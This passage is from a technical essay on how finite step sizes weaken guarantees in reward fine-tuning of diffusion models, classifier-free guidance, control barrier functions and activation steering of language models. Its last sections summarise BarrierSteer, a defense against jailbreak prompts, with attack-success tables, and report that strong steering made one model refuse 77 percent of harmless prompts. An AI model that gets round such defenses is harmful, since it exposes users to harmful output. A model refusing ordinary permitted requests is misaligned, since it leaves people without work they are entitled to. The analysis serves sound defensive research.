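Their theorem states that fine-tuning must use one particular schedule if developers are to sample from p* afterwards with any noise strength they like, including none. For flow matching it is

σ(t)² = 2(1 − t)/t

Some schedules with more noise are also memoryless, but the fine-tuned network then works only with the schedule used in training. The schedule above differs because it makes the base sampler the exact time reversal of the noising process. Tilting changes how often each output occurs but not how noise would be added to it. The tilted sampler is therefore the exact reversal of noising applied to p*, and its drift contains the velocity that a model trained on data from p* would learn.

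At t = 0 the required noise is infinite, so a program has to cut it off. A Gaussian example measures the damage. Let the base distribution be N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the reward be ax. Then p* is N(a, 1). Suppose the program skips the time before t0 and starts from a correct draw of the base model's distribution at t0. If ρ is the correlation between this starting point and the output, a fraction ρ² of the output's variance comes from the starting point, which the control can't change. Tilting shifts the mean by a times the remaining variance, so the fine-tuned mean is

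a(1 − ρ²), with ρ² = t0²/(t0² + (1 − t0)²)

The same reasoning applies to a constant noise strength σ from time 0, for which ρ² is exp(−πσ²/2).

| Noise during fine-tuning | Shortfall in the mean |
|---|---|
| memoryless from t0 = 0.025 | 0.07% |
| memoryless from t0 = 0.1 | 1.2% |
| memoryless from t0 = 0.3 | 16% |
| constant, σ = 2 | 0.2% |
| constant, σ = 1 | 21% |
| constant, σ = 0.5 | 68% |
| none | 100% |

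Cutting off the infinite noise is therefore cheap if t0 is small, while fine-tuning with little noise largely defeats the purpose.

### What the program does

The code of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues takes 40 steps of size h = 0.025 and replaces the schedule with

σ(t)² = 2(1 − t + h)/(t + h)

This noise schedule starts at 82 instead of infinity. In the Gaussian example, with the exact drift for this schedule, the first Euler-Maruyama step produces a variance of 2.05 instead of the correct 0.95. Later steps reduce the variance, which is 0.999 after all 40, so the best control on this grid gives a mean of 0.999a. The strong early noise causes the large error in the first step, but it also makes the final result depend little on that error.

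If the developer then switches to noiseless sampling with 40 Euler steps and the exact velocity for p*, the mean is exactly a, but ordinary discretization error makes the standard deviation about 3 percent too small.

To learn the control, Adjoint Matching first runs the current model from noise to output with the memoryless schedule. It then computes the gradient of the reward at the output and carries it backwards in time through the base model's drift. This gives a signal at each earlier time that shows which direction the sampler should have moved. The network learns to match this signal, multiplied by σ(t). The optimal control is the only stationary point of the average loss, so an ideal learner can't get stuck at any other control.

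The code also departs from the theory at early and late times. The signal is very large at early times, so the code caps the loss. Only about a quarter of the terms from the first ten steps fall below the cap, and the others contribute no gradient. At late times the theory requires almost no noise, which keeps the fine-tuned velocity close to the base model's and slows learning. The added h in the numerator of σ² roughly doubles its value at the last step, from 0.05 to 0.1. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller value is theoretically correct but found that the larger one sped up fine-tuning substantially.

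They fine-tuned a text-to-image model using the ImageReward score, multiplied by λ, as the reward. The table gives scores for noiseless sampling. HPSv2 is a model of human preferences that they did not train on. DRaFT-1 is a competing method that maximizes the reward without a KL penalty.

| Model | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
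| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 24.5 | 37.2 |
| DRaFT-1 | 24.4 | 27.4 |

Adjoint Matching kept more diversity than DRaFT-1 at about the same preference score. A KL penalty should have this effect, but the result does not establish that the outputs follow the target distribution p*, whose probabilities nobody can compute for images. The direct comparison with p* was in one dimension, where the memoryless schedule reproduced p* and constant noise did not.

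### Models that fit one time grid

Many fine-tuning methods treat each sampling step as an action and apply ordinary reinforcement learning. This is valid for a fixed grid of times, and with the right noise the optimum is the reward-tilted version of the distribution the base sampler produces on that grid. But training never evaluates the network at times between the grid points.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Score as Action* that the gains can depend on the grid. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4 on one prompt with DDPO, a method of this kind, using 50 sampling steps. Fine-tuning raised the average reward by 0.046 when the model sampled with 50 steps. The gain was less than 0.016 with 100 steps, and it was also much smaller with 25. An exact tilt of the continuous-time model would keep its gain on a finer grid, so most of this improvement was specific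 to the 50-step grid. The test covered only one prompt and the gain was small, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

The results for Adjoint Matching were better. The model trained with 40 steps scored about the same when sampled with 100 or 200 steps, and slightly higher on diversity. With 20 steps it did worse, and with 10 it did much worse and kept its advantage over DRaFT-1 only on diversity. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues suggest fine-tuning with many steps if the model will later sample with many. The two experiments differ in model, prompts and method, so we can't tell which difference prevented the overfitting.

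*Score as Action* defines the fine-tuning problem in continuous time, with the score as the action that the learner chooses, so the learned score works with any solver. The paper equates the KL divergence between final outputs with the Girsanov integral over the whole path, but in general the integral is only an upper bound. The two are equal at the optimum under memoryless noise, where the tilt of the path distribution depends only on the final output.

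### Errors in the learned control

The exact control at an intermediate point depends on the average of exp(r) over all outputs still reachable from there. Computing this average exactly takes too much compute, so methods approximate it. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) expresses Adjoint Matching and many other methods as versions of one loss that differ mainly in how they approximate this average.

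Several methods score the denoiser's prediction, which is the average of the reachable outputs, instead of the outputs themselves. Lee and colleagues find that this gives a steady signal but a severe bias when much noise remains. Suppose the outputs are −1 and 1 with equal probability, and the reward is x². Both outputs score 1, so the correct control is zero. But halfway between them the prediction is 0, which scores 0, so the method wrongly pushes samples away from the middle. Methods that use only the reward values of finished samples avoid this bias, but their signal gets noisier towards the end of sampling. Neither problem goes away with a smaller h.

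Beltran-Velez and colleagues prove that, in noiseless sampling, a base model with a small average error can still send almost all samples into a region of low reward. This happens because early errors carry the samples to places with little training data.

A guarantee does exist if the velocity is accurate everywhere. With a maximum error of ε, a reward between 0 and 1 with Lipschitz constant L_r, and a velocity with Lipschitz constant L_v, the average reward is off by at most

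ε × L_r × (exp(L_v) − 1)/L_v

With ε = 0.01, L_r = 10 and L_v = 5, this bound is about 2.9, so it doesn't constrain a quantity that never exceeds 1. Rewards for images can have a very large L_r, since a few pixels along an edge can determine whether a hand looks well formed.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Adjoint Matching, then trained a second copy on the first copy's outputs with the ordinary score-matching loss. The second copy's reward stayed well below the first's. Fine-tuning with Adjoint Matching has an advantage here because it trains on the model's own samples and measures the reward directly.

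Tilting can also correct errors in the base model. If the reward is the logarithm of the data's density divided by the base model's density, then p* is the data distribution. Beltran-Velez and colleagues estimate this ratio by training a classifier to distinguish real images from generated ones, using features from a separate pretrained network. Fine-tuning with this estimate reduced one model's Fréchet inception distance from 9.38 to 2.62. The method reduces approximation error only in properties that the features capture.

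### Fine-tuning without noise

The strong early noise slows training, and the leading image models normally sample without noise. Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) therefore remove the noise in *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*. Doing so in the earlier control problem would make the penalty for any change infinite, so they instead penalize the size of the change in velocity. They state that their method does not produce exactly p*.

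In the Gaussian example with reward ax, the deterministic method's optimal control shifts every sample by the same amount. A suitable penalty strength makes that amount exactly a, which gives the correct distribution, N(a, 1). With the reward −x²/2 and the same penalty strength, the method gives a variance of 0.25, but the target variance is 0.5. The method moves each starting point toward higher reward and adds no randomness, so the outputs cluster too tightly around the reward's peak. Changing the penalty strength to correct the second case would make the first wrong.

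In return, fine-tuning is much faster. Guo and colleagues also backpropagate the reward gradient through only the last few steps, where it has the most influence. On FLUX.2-Klein, an image model with 4 billion parameters, this cut the time per update from 345 to 32 seconds. They report better preference scores and more diversity than competing methods. A developer who wants good images may accept this tradeoff, but a safety argument that relies on the probabilities under p* no longer applies.

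### Classifier-free guidance

Image generators also use a method that needs no fine-tuning. Classifier-free guidance combines two scores, one for images that fit a condition c, such as a prompt, and one for images in general:

guided score = γ ∇log p_v(x|c) + (1 − γ) ∇log p_v(x)

Here v is the remaining noise variance and γ is the guidance weight. A weight of 1 gives ordinary conditional sampling, and developers use larger weights to make images match the prompt more closely.

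Guidance is usually justified by the fact that at v = 0 this is the score of a distribution proportional to p(x) p(c|x)^γ, which is the reward-tilted distribution for the reward γ log p(c|x). But a sampler for that distribution needs its score at every noise level, which requires tilting the distribution before adding noise, and guidance tilts after adding noise. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry et al., 2024) proves that the two orders give different results, so guidance doesn't sample from the tilted distribution even with exact scores and infinitely small steps.

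A Gaussian example in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) shows the size of the error. With p(x) = N(0, 2), p(x|c) = N(0, 1) and guidance weight γ = 3, the target has variance 0.5. The guided SDE gives a variance of (2 − 2^(2−2γ))/(2γ − 1) = 0.3875, and the guided ODE gives 2^(1−γ) = 0.25. A target with variance 0.25 would correspond to γ = 7, so the ODE's effective guidance weight is more than twice the chosen one. The SDE and the ODE give the same distribution without guidance, but they differ here because the guided score is not the score of any single noising process.

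The error builds up at intermediate noise levels. At v = 0, guidance pulls x towards zero with strength 2x, which is correct. At v = 1 its strength is 0.83x, while the correct value is 0.67x. Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive an exact formula for the accumulated effect. With Brownian noising, the guided ODE produces a density proportional to

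p(x|c)^γ p(x)^(1−γ) × exp(−½γ(γ − 1) ∫ |gap|² dv)

where the gap is the difference between the two scores along the path that ends at x. In the example, the target density is proportional to exp(−x²) and the correction is another factor of exp(−x²). Together they give exp(−2x²), which has variance 0.25.

If the gap is the same at every x, the correction is a constant and guidance is exact. This happens when both distributions are normal with equal variances. For p(x) = N(0, 1) and p(x|c) = N(1, 1), a weight of 3 gives N(3, 1), which is the target. A test on such an example would wrongly suggest that guidance always works.

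### How far guidance can stray

Chidambaram and colleagues also study data with two classes that never overlap. Every image in the chosen class then meets the condition with certainty, so the target is the same for every weight. As the weight grows, guidance still pushes almost all samples to the edge of the chosen class that is farthest from the other class.

For an equal mixture of N(1, 1) and N(−1, 1), guidance towards the first component with weight 1 + w provably puts almost all samples beyond √w when w is large. The target distribution moves much less. At w = 100, its density peaks near 2.5, while √w is 10.

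Errors in the learned scores make large weights riskier. Chidambaram and colleagues construct examples in which both scores have an average squared error of at most ε, but guidance sends almost all samples outside the data's range once the weight w exceeds a threshold. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this threshold is √(log log(1/ε)). Reducing ε from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ raises it only from about 1.6 to 2.3, so more training would not make a large weight safe in these examples. The guided path moves out past the data before returning, so it crosses regions where the scores can be inaccurate even when their average error is small.

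Guidance can leave samples too spread out rather than too concentrated. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) solves a case where the conditional distribution has several peaks and the unconditional one is a single normal distribution. Guidance moves the peaks apart and widens them, while shifting probability towards the output that the sampler reaches from a starting noise of exactly zero. For conditional peaks at −3 and 3 with variance 1, an unconditional N(0, 1) and γ = 3, the target has peaks at −9 and 9 with variance 1. Under the paper's formula, the middle 80 percent of the positive outputs lie between about 6.3 and 9.7, compared with 7.7 and 10.3 for the target, so the guided outputs are too spread out and too close to the center.

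Varying the weight with the noise level can reduce the error. In the example with variances 2 and 1, the weight

γ(v) = 1.5(1 + v)/(0.5 + v)

makes the guided score exactly right at every noise level. It starts near 1.5 when the noise is strong and rises to 3 at the end. In general no such schedule exists, because the error depends on x and a schedule sets only one number per noise level. Chen, Xu and Bu (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, search for the schedule whose outputs come closest to the target in KL divergence. On two large image generators, the learned schedules matched or improved on constant weights in the balance between fitting the prompt and covering the data.

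Another repair is to run many small Langevin steps at zero noise. Bradley and Nakkiran showed that the guided SDE alternates between denoising with the conditional score and taking a Langevin step towards the distribution obtained by noising first and then tilting. At zero noise that distribution is the target, so enough small steps would converge to it, apart from the usual discretization bias, though samples would move slowly between peaks.

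### Resampling and rejection

A program can also sample from p* by filtering finished outputs. In rejection sampling, it draws x from the base model and accepts it with probability exp(r(x) − r_max), where r_max is the highest possible reward. The accepted outputs follow p* exactly for any step size h, because p_base here is the distribution the program actually produces. Rejection sampling does not remove any difference between that distribution and the ideal one.

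The program makes an average of exp(r_max)/Z draws per accepted output, so the number of draws depends on how rare high rewards are. If r_max is 10 and nearly all outputs score close to 0, it makes about 22,000 draws for each output it accepts.

A method that takes less computation draws a fixed number M of candidates and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r). Its outputs only approximately follow p*. In the earlier example, where half the outputs are good and p* makes 90 percent of them good, two candidates give 70 percent, four give 83 percent and sixteen give 89 percent.

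With a diffusion model, the program can select during sampling instead of at the end. At each step it draws several candidates for the next state and favors those with a high expected reward. Other versions keep a population of samples, copy the promising ones and drop the rest. If the program could compute the exact average of exp(r) over the outputs reachable from each state, and select exactly in proportion to it, the final output would follow p*. In practice it estimates that average and uses a limited number of candidates.

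Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, bound the total variation error from estimating these averages with finitely many samples. Their bound assumes that the reward lies between two known limits and that selection at each step is exact, as if there were unlimited candidates, so it does not cover the error from having only M candidates. They also cite separate results on approximate rejection sampling and on finite populations.

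Results of this kind require a bounded reward. If the base distribution is N(0, 1) and the reward is ax, the reward has no maximum, so rejection sampling is impossible. Selecting from a set of candidates is still possible, but a few large weights dominate. At a = 3, the average squared weight is about 8,100 times the square of the average weight, so roughly 8,100 candidates carry as much information as one sample from p*.

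Correcting guidance has the same problem. Based on Jiang and Ma's formula, one could weight each guided output to cancel the unwanted factor. In the Gaussian example, this weight is exp(x²) for outputs with variance 0.25. Its average is finite but its variance is infinite, so estimates from weighted samples converge slowly and unreliably. Jiang and Ma mention an earlier method, Feynman-Kac correctors, for sampling from the intended product of the two distributions.

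A model can have a good average reward and still produce a few terrible outputs. Liang and Yu therefore also consider an objective that combines the average cost, where cost is the negative of the reward, with the average cost over the worst outputs, for example the worst 5 percent. The optimum is again a tilted distribution, for a modified cost that rises more steeply above a threshold. If the two averages have equal weight and the second covers the worst 5 percent, the modified cost rises 21 times as steeply above the threshold as below it.

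The program searches for this threshold, and the function it searches can have several local optima. Liang and Yu add a quadratic penalty around a chosen guess, which leaves a single optimum if the penalty is strong enough. With the numbers above and a KL penalty of strength 1, the quadratic penalty's coefficient must exceed 25. The resulting loss in the objective is then bounded by 12.5 times the squared distance between the guess and the best threshold, so keeping that bound below 0.01 requires a guess within about 0.03. A much weaker penalty suffices if the cost is convex and bounded and the base distribution has a log-concave density, which rules out distributions with several separate peaks.

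## Barrier functions checked only at intervals

Tilting and filtering make harmful outputs rarer. Engineers who build robots and vehicles often want a stricter guarantee, that the system never leaves a set of safe states. They usually use a barrier function b of the state, which is non-negative exactly when the state is safe. For a robot near a wall, b could be the distance to the wall.

### The barrier condition

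The controller chooses its inputs so that b never falls too fast:

db/dt ≥ −αb

Here α is a positive number. Under the condition, b can fall quickly while it is large, more slowly as it shrinks, and not at all when b = 0. If b always falls at the fastest permitted rate, it follows the curve b(0) exp(−αt), which never reaches zero. It can't drop below this curve, so a system that starts safe stays safe. If the system starts outside the safe set, b must rise, and the violation shrinks at least as fast as exp(−αt).

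Usually another program proposes an input, and the controller changes it as little as possible to meet the condition. For most systems the condition is linear in the input, so the controller can find the smallest change by solving a small optimization problem called a quadratic program.

A digital controller measures the state, computes an input and holds that input for a time h until the next measurement. Suppose x′ = u, the safe states are x ≥ 0, b = x and α = 5. The condition is then u ≥ −5x, so the fastest permitted approach to the boundary is u = −5x. With continuous updates, x stays positive. If the controller measures x₀ and holds the input for 0.3 time units, x changes by −1.5x₀ and ends at −0.5x₀, which is unsafe. Each hold is an Euler step with λ = 5, and x changes sign only when h exceeds 1/λ, so holds of at most 0.2 are safe. The condition is true at the measurement but fails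 immediately afterwards, because the permitted speed shrinks with x while the actual speed stays the same.

### Margins for the time between checks

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, prove conditions that a controller checks only at the measurements but that keep the system safe in between. They add a margin ν to the barrier condition:

db/dt ≥ −αb + ν

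One choice of ν assumes that the system's speed is at most Δ, so it travels at most hΔ during a hold. If the gap between the two sides of the original condition changes by at most L per unit of distance, a margin of ν = LhΔ is enough. In the example, with u between −1 and 1 and h = 0.3, L is 5 and the margin is 1.5. A system that starts at 0.5 and always approaches zero as fast as the new condition permits moves to 0.2, 0.35 and then 0.275, and eventually settles at 0.3. It stays safe but can no longer settle any closer to the boundary. Breeden and colleagues call this loss the physical margin, defined as the largest b at which the controller may no longer let b fall.

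Their best condition uses the second derivative of b. Let M be a limit on how fast db/dt can fall during a hold, and let γ be a number above 0 and at most 1. The condition is

db/dt ≥ −(γ/h)b + hM/2

At time τ into the hold, b is then at least (1 − γτ/h)b₀ + τ(h − τ)M/2, where b₀ is its value at the measurement. Neither term is negative, so the system stays safe throughout the hold. In the example, M is zero because the speed is constant during a hold. With γ = 1, the controller may therefore bring x to zero in one step, but never past it. In general, the physical margin is h²M/(2γ), so halving the step size h reduces the margin to a quarter.

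Breeden and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot that had to drive around an obstacle of radius 10. The table gives the smallest physical margin that each type of condition allows. The earlier condition bounds movement during a hold by using an exponential factor like the one in the error bound for Euler steps.

| Condition | h = 0.1 | h = 0.01 | h = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, exponential | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 0.010 |
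| Speed limit | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 |
| Second derivative | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

When a second obstacle left a corridor only 0.3 units wide, the robot got through with the second-derivative condition and stopped with the others.

A margin can also require more force than the system has. Breeden and colleagues prove that two conditions together guarantee a valid input always exists. The first is that, for some positive constants Γ and m, in every safe state some input can achieve db/dt ≥ −Γb + m. The second is that h is no larger than either γ/Γ or 2m/M. A weak actuator therefore requires more frequent measurements.

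*Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed, 2023) shows how disturbances and measurement errors add to the margin. In the same example with h = 0.1, the speed-limit condition gives a physical margin of 0.1. If the measured position can be wrong by 0.05 and an outside force can add up to 0.2 to the speed, the paper's condition raises the margin to 0.21. More frequent measurements can't reduce it below 0.09.

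*Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues, 2022) objects that the constants in such margins are hard to estimate, and that overestimates make the controller too cautious unless it measures extremely often. The paper proves a weaker property called practical safety, which means that for any distance R, a small enough h keeps the system within R of the safe set at the measurements. The system may leave the safe set slightly, and the theorem does not cover the time between measurements. Taylor and colleagues argue that violations between frequent measurements can be inconsequential or even undetectable. That is reasonable for a robot keeping its distance from a wall, but less so for one at the edge of a cliff. A designer could instead aim for a set that lies R inside the true safe set, which brings back a margin.

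### Noise and the refuted theorem

All these margins assume that the system can move only a limited distance during a hold. Brownian motion has no such limit. If the state follows an SDE, so does b:

db = μ dt + s dW

The drift μ includes the average effect of the noise when b is curved, and s is the strength of the noise in b. Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, proposed a "zero" barrier condition that closely resembles the noise-free one: μ ≥ −b wherever b is positive. Clark stated a theorem that a controller meeting this condition keeps the system safe for all time with probability 1, and several later papers relied on it.

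*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) shows that the theorem is false, using plain Brownian motion and b = x. The drift is zero, which is at least −x for every positive x, so the theorem's condition holds. But Brownian motion that starts at 1 has a 32 percent chance of reaching zero by time 1 and a 92 percent chance by time 100. It is certain to reach zero eventually, so the probability that it stays positive forever is 0, while the theorem gives 1.

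Clark compares b with a second process that should always stay below it. He picks a level θ, marks the successive times at which b crosses θ downwards and upwards, and proves the comparison by induction, one interval at a time. The induction covers all time only if the crossing times go to infinity. But a Brownian path crosses a level infinitely often immediately after touching it. All the crossing times after the start therefore coincide with probability 1, as So and colleagues show, and the induction never gets past the moment when b first reaches θ.

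Clark had also proposed a "reciprocal" barrier B, such as 1/b, which goes to infinity at the boundary. The proof of its guarantee used the same induction. Although So and colleagues could neither repair that argument nor find a counterexample, they proved the guarantee another way. They showed that, with high probability, B stays below a process whose average grows only linearly. Such a process is unlikely to become very large in a limited time, so B stays finite and the system never reaches the boundary.

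Setting B = 1/b turns this result into a corrected condition for b:

μ ≥ s²/b − b²κ(b)

Here κ is any increasing function with κ(0) = 0. The last term vanishes at the boundary, so the drift away from the boundary must grow at least roughly as fast as s²/b.

A drift that becomes infinite as b approaches zero can still be too weak to keep the system safe. If μ/s² equals a constant c times b^(−p), and the noise does not fade, b reaches zero with positive probability whenever p is below 1. This happens, for example, with a drift of 1/√b and constant noise. If p is 1, the system stays safe when c is at least 1/2, so the corrected condition requires about twice the necessary drift.

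No real actuator can supply unlimited force. A limited drift can still give the guarantee if the noise fades near the boundary, because only the ratio μ/s² has to grow. Higham's process dX = (2 − X) dt + √X dW stays positive because this ratio is about 2/X near zero.

### Finite steps break the corrected condition

The process db = (1/b) dt + dW satisfies the corrected condition and never reaches zero. Starting from b = √h, one Euler-Maruyama step gives

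b(new) = √h + h/√h + √h Z = √h(2 + Z)

The value after the step is negative whenever the normal draw Z is below −2, which has a probability of 2.3 percent. The step size h cancels out, so this probability is the same for every h. The step is less likely to cross zero from any other starting point.

Smaller steps help only because b then comes within √h of the boundary less often. The exact process, started at 1, has probability √h of ever falling to √h, which is 10 percent for h = 0.01 and 1 percent for h = 0.0001. Making exits ten times rarer therefore takes about a hundred times as many steps. A simulation that crosses zero is unlikely to recover, because for negative b the drift 1/b points away from the safe set.

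In a physical system, noise also acts during the hold. If a controller starts at b = √h and holds the drift at 1/√h, b touches zero during the hold with probability 9.0 percent, but is below zero at the end with probability only 2.3 percent. A monitor that checks b only at the measurement times therefore misses three exits in four.

An implicit step fixes the simulation by solving b(new) = b + h/b(new) + √h Z, which always has a positive solution and takes one square root per step to compute. A real controller can't use this fix because it would have to know the noise before choosing its input. It can still aim to bound the probability of leaving the safe set within a fixed time. The counterexample does not refute guarantees of this kind, and So and colleagues mention an earlier work that used the zero barrier only for them.

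### Constraining each denoising step

Diffusion models can also plan a robot's movements. The output is then a path, which is a list of future states, and denoising turns a random list into a sensible one. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, apply the barrier condition during denoising. After each step, their program divides the change in the path by the step size h to get a velocity. It then solves a quadratic program for the nearest velocity u that satisfies

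∇b · u ≥ −α(b)

at every state on the path, where α is now an increasing function with α(0) = 0, and moves the path with u instead. The correction comes after the program has drawn the noise for that step, so the Brownian counterexample does not apply.

Denoising starts from random states, many of them unsafe, so the path has to enter the safe set before denoising ends. Xiao and colleagues state that it does so with "almost probability 1". The continuous-time condition alone does not ensure this. With α(b) = 5b, a state that starts at b = −1 can still be at −0.007 after one unit of time and never has to reach zero. Their definition requires α to be Lipschitz, and no Lipschitz α forces the state to reach zero in finite time.

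Another version of the method avoids this problem. It requires b ≥ c, where the bound c starts below the initial value of b and rises to zero by the end of denoising. The path therefore starts inside the permitted set and only has to stay there. This version also lets states cross an obstacle early in denoising, whereas under the basic condition a state that has become safe can get stuck on the wrong side. The proof still treats denoising as continuous in time.

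The table gives results for the basic version with the more complex constraints in each task. The constraint value should be at least zero.

| Task | Constraint, ordinary model | Constraint, SafeDiffuser | Score, ordinary model | Score, SafeDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | −0.894 | −0.0000005 | 1.02 | 0.77 |
| Walking robot | −4.891 | −0.00000007 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Hopping robot | −1.862 | −0.00000006 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
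| Robot arm | −0.065 | 0.069 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

The drop in the maze score is uncertain because scores vary widely between runs, with standard deviations above 0.7. The correction raised the computing time per step in the maze from 0.007 to 0.106 seconds. Xiao and colleagues attribute the slightly negative values to computation errors or to effects between samples. Rounding seems the more likely cause, because the maze and hopping values have magnitudes of 2⁻²¹ and 2⁻²⁴, which are typical rounding errors for 32-bit numbers near 1.

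The constraint covers only the states listed in the path. If a round obstacle has radius 1, the straight line between two safe states 0.5 apart can cut 0.03 into it. Xiao and colleagues leave safety between the listed states to a separate low-level controller.

Other planners use the barrier's gradient only to nudge the path towards safety. Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) point out in *D-SafeMPC* that such guidance enforces no hard constraint on the final path, so they run an optimizer with explicit safety constraints after each guided step. These constraints use the discrete-time barrier condition, which limits how much b may fall from one state to the next and so needs no assumption about derivatives. They keep every state in the planned sequence safe if the model of the robot's motion is exact and the optimizer finds a solution.

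### Steering a language model's activations

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which it updates layer by layer. Activation steering changes the model's behavior by editing these numbers as it generates text. The simplest method adds a fixed vector, for example the average activation for truthful answers minus the average for false ones. *ODESTEER* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) interprets this edit as one Euler step of length T along the equation a′ = v(a), where a is the activation and v(a) is the steering direction. The edited activation is a + Tv(a), so a larger T means stronger steering.

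Zhao and colleagues define b as the logarithm of the density of desired activations divided by that of undesired ones, and steer along its gradient. If both densities are normal with the same spread in every direction, the gradient is the difference between the two averages everywhere, so one large step gives the same result as many small ones.

With other densities, the number of steps matters. Suppose each activation is a single number a, and desired activations follow N(0, 0.25) while undesired ones follow N(0, 1). The two averages are equal, so the usual fixed vector is zero. The barrier is b = ln 2 − 1.5a² and its gradient is −3a. From a = 2, where b is −5.3, a single step of length 1 overshoots to −4, where b is −23.3. Ten steps of length 0.1 end near 0.06, where b is 0.69.

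Zhao and colleagues' method, ODESteer, learns b from examples using polynomial features and takes many small steps. They report improvements over earlier steering methods of 5.7 percent on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods; 2.5 percent on UltraFeedback, which they use for helpfulness; and 2.4 percent on RealToxicityPrompts, which tests for toxic text.

Their theoretical guarantee is that if steering always increases b, the activation eventually enters the safe region, where b ≥ 0, and stays there. They describe this as a simplified form of a known result, but the simplified form is incorrect. Suppose an activation has two components, x and y, with b = x, x′ = exp(−y) and y′ = 1. Then b always increases, but if the activation starts at (−2, 0), b only approaches −1. Steering that follows the gradient of b can also stop at a local peak where b is still negative.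 A correct version would require b to rise at some minimum rate outside the safe region.

Even a correct version of the guarantee would cover only the artificial time during which the program edits the activation. The model's remaining layers then process the edited activation, and the steering equation does not describe those layers. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) criticizes barrier methods of this kind as reactive. It proposes instead to approximate the language model as a linear system that changes over time and compute the steering from that approximation.

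### What a learned barrier guarantees

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, use barriers to defend language models against prompts designed to produce harmful answers. Their method, BarrierSteer, trains small neural networks to be non-negative on activations from safe responses and negative on those from unsafe ones. Every token inherits the label of its whole response, so harmless words in a harmful answer count as unsafe. The program combines the networks b₁ to b_K into one smooth barrier B that never exceeds the smallest of them:

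B = −(1/k) ln(exp(−kb₁) + … + exp(−kb_K))

Here k is a positive constant. B ≥ 0 therefore implies that every barrier is non-negative.

When an activation violates a barrier, the program treats the change since the previous token as a velocity and finds the nearest velocity u that satisfies ∇B · u ≥ −αB. A formula gives u directly, so steering takes 2.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 191 milliseconds for SaP, an earlier method that solves an optimization problem at each token.

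Tran and colleagues' theorem states that an update keeps a safe activation safe and multiplies the violation of an unsafe one by at most exp(−α). It assumes that the barriers are smooth and that a simple equation describes the activation well over one step. With α = 0.01, the value in their main experiments, the theorem guarantees only that an update removes at least about 1 percent of the violation.

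Tran and colleagues acknowledge that one finite step might not reach the safe set, even with a larger α. With b = 1 − a² and α = 1, the smallest step from a = 2 that satisfies the condition ends at a = 1.25, which is still unsafe.

The measured effect is much larger than 1 percent. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. An adaptive attack adjusts its prompt to the defended model.

| Model | Standard attacks, undefended | Standard attacks, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, undefended | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
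|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

Such a small α may work because the program starts the step at the previous token's activation, while the proof starts it at the unsafe activation. If the previous activation was safe and the boundary is flat, the new activation is safe after a single step, but if the previous activation was far outside the safe set, the new one stays far outside.

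Tran and colleagues conclude that the method largely preserves the models' abilities, which is true of three models. But Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 24.9 to 13.0 percent. Raising α to 1 on that model reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks to 3 percent, but also made the model refuse 77 percent of harmless prompts in a test of excessive caution, up from 28 percent without steering.

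The choice of k also affects the results in a way the theorem does not predict. With 14 separately trained barriers for different kinds of harm, 0.9 percent of responses were harmful at k = 0.01 and 7.6 percent at k = 50, although the theorem covers both settings and k = 50 approximates the true safe set far more closely. Tran and colleagues attribute the difference to a small k taking more of the barriers into account. But a small k also makes the correction much stronger. When all 14 barriers have the same value, B is lower than that value by ln(14)/k, which is 264 at k = 0.01 and 0.05 at k = 50. The lower rate of harmful responses at k = 0.01 may therefore come from the stronger correction.

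The discretization error here is easy to repair. Nothing happens between two edits of an activation, so the program could compute B after each edit and repeat the edit until B is non-negative. Each repetition would require evaluating the barriers and their gradients again, and the search could still get stuck where the gradient vanishes. A non-negative B would guarantee only that the networks classify the activation as safe. Tran and colleagues state that their method gives no worst-case guarantee about text, because the networks learn from limited data and later layers can turn an activation classified as safe into harmful text.

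## Reinforcement learning with very short time steps

In reinforcement learning, a smaller step size h can make a program fail at a task that it learns well with a larger one. In most of the earlier cases, reducing h brings the program closer to its ideal model, even if progress is slow or requires much more computation. A reinforcement learning agent tries actions, receives rewards and learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. If designers can express what they want as a reward, a proof that the agent finds the best policy is an alignment guarantee.

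### What Q-learning guarantees

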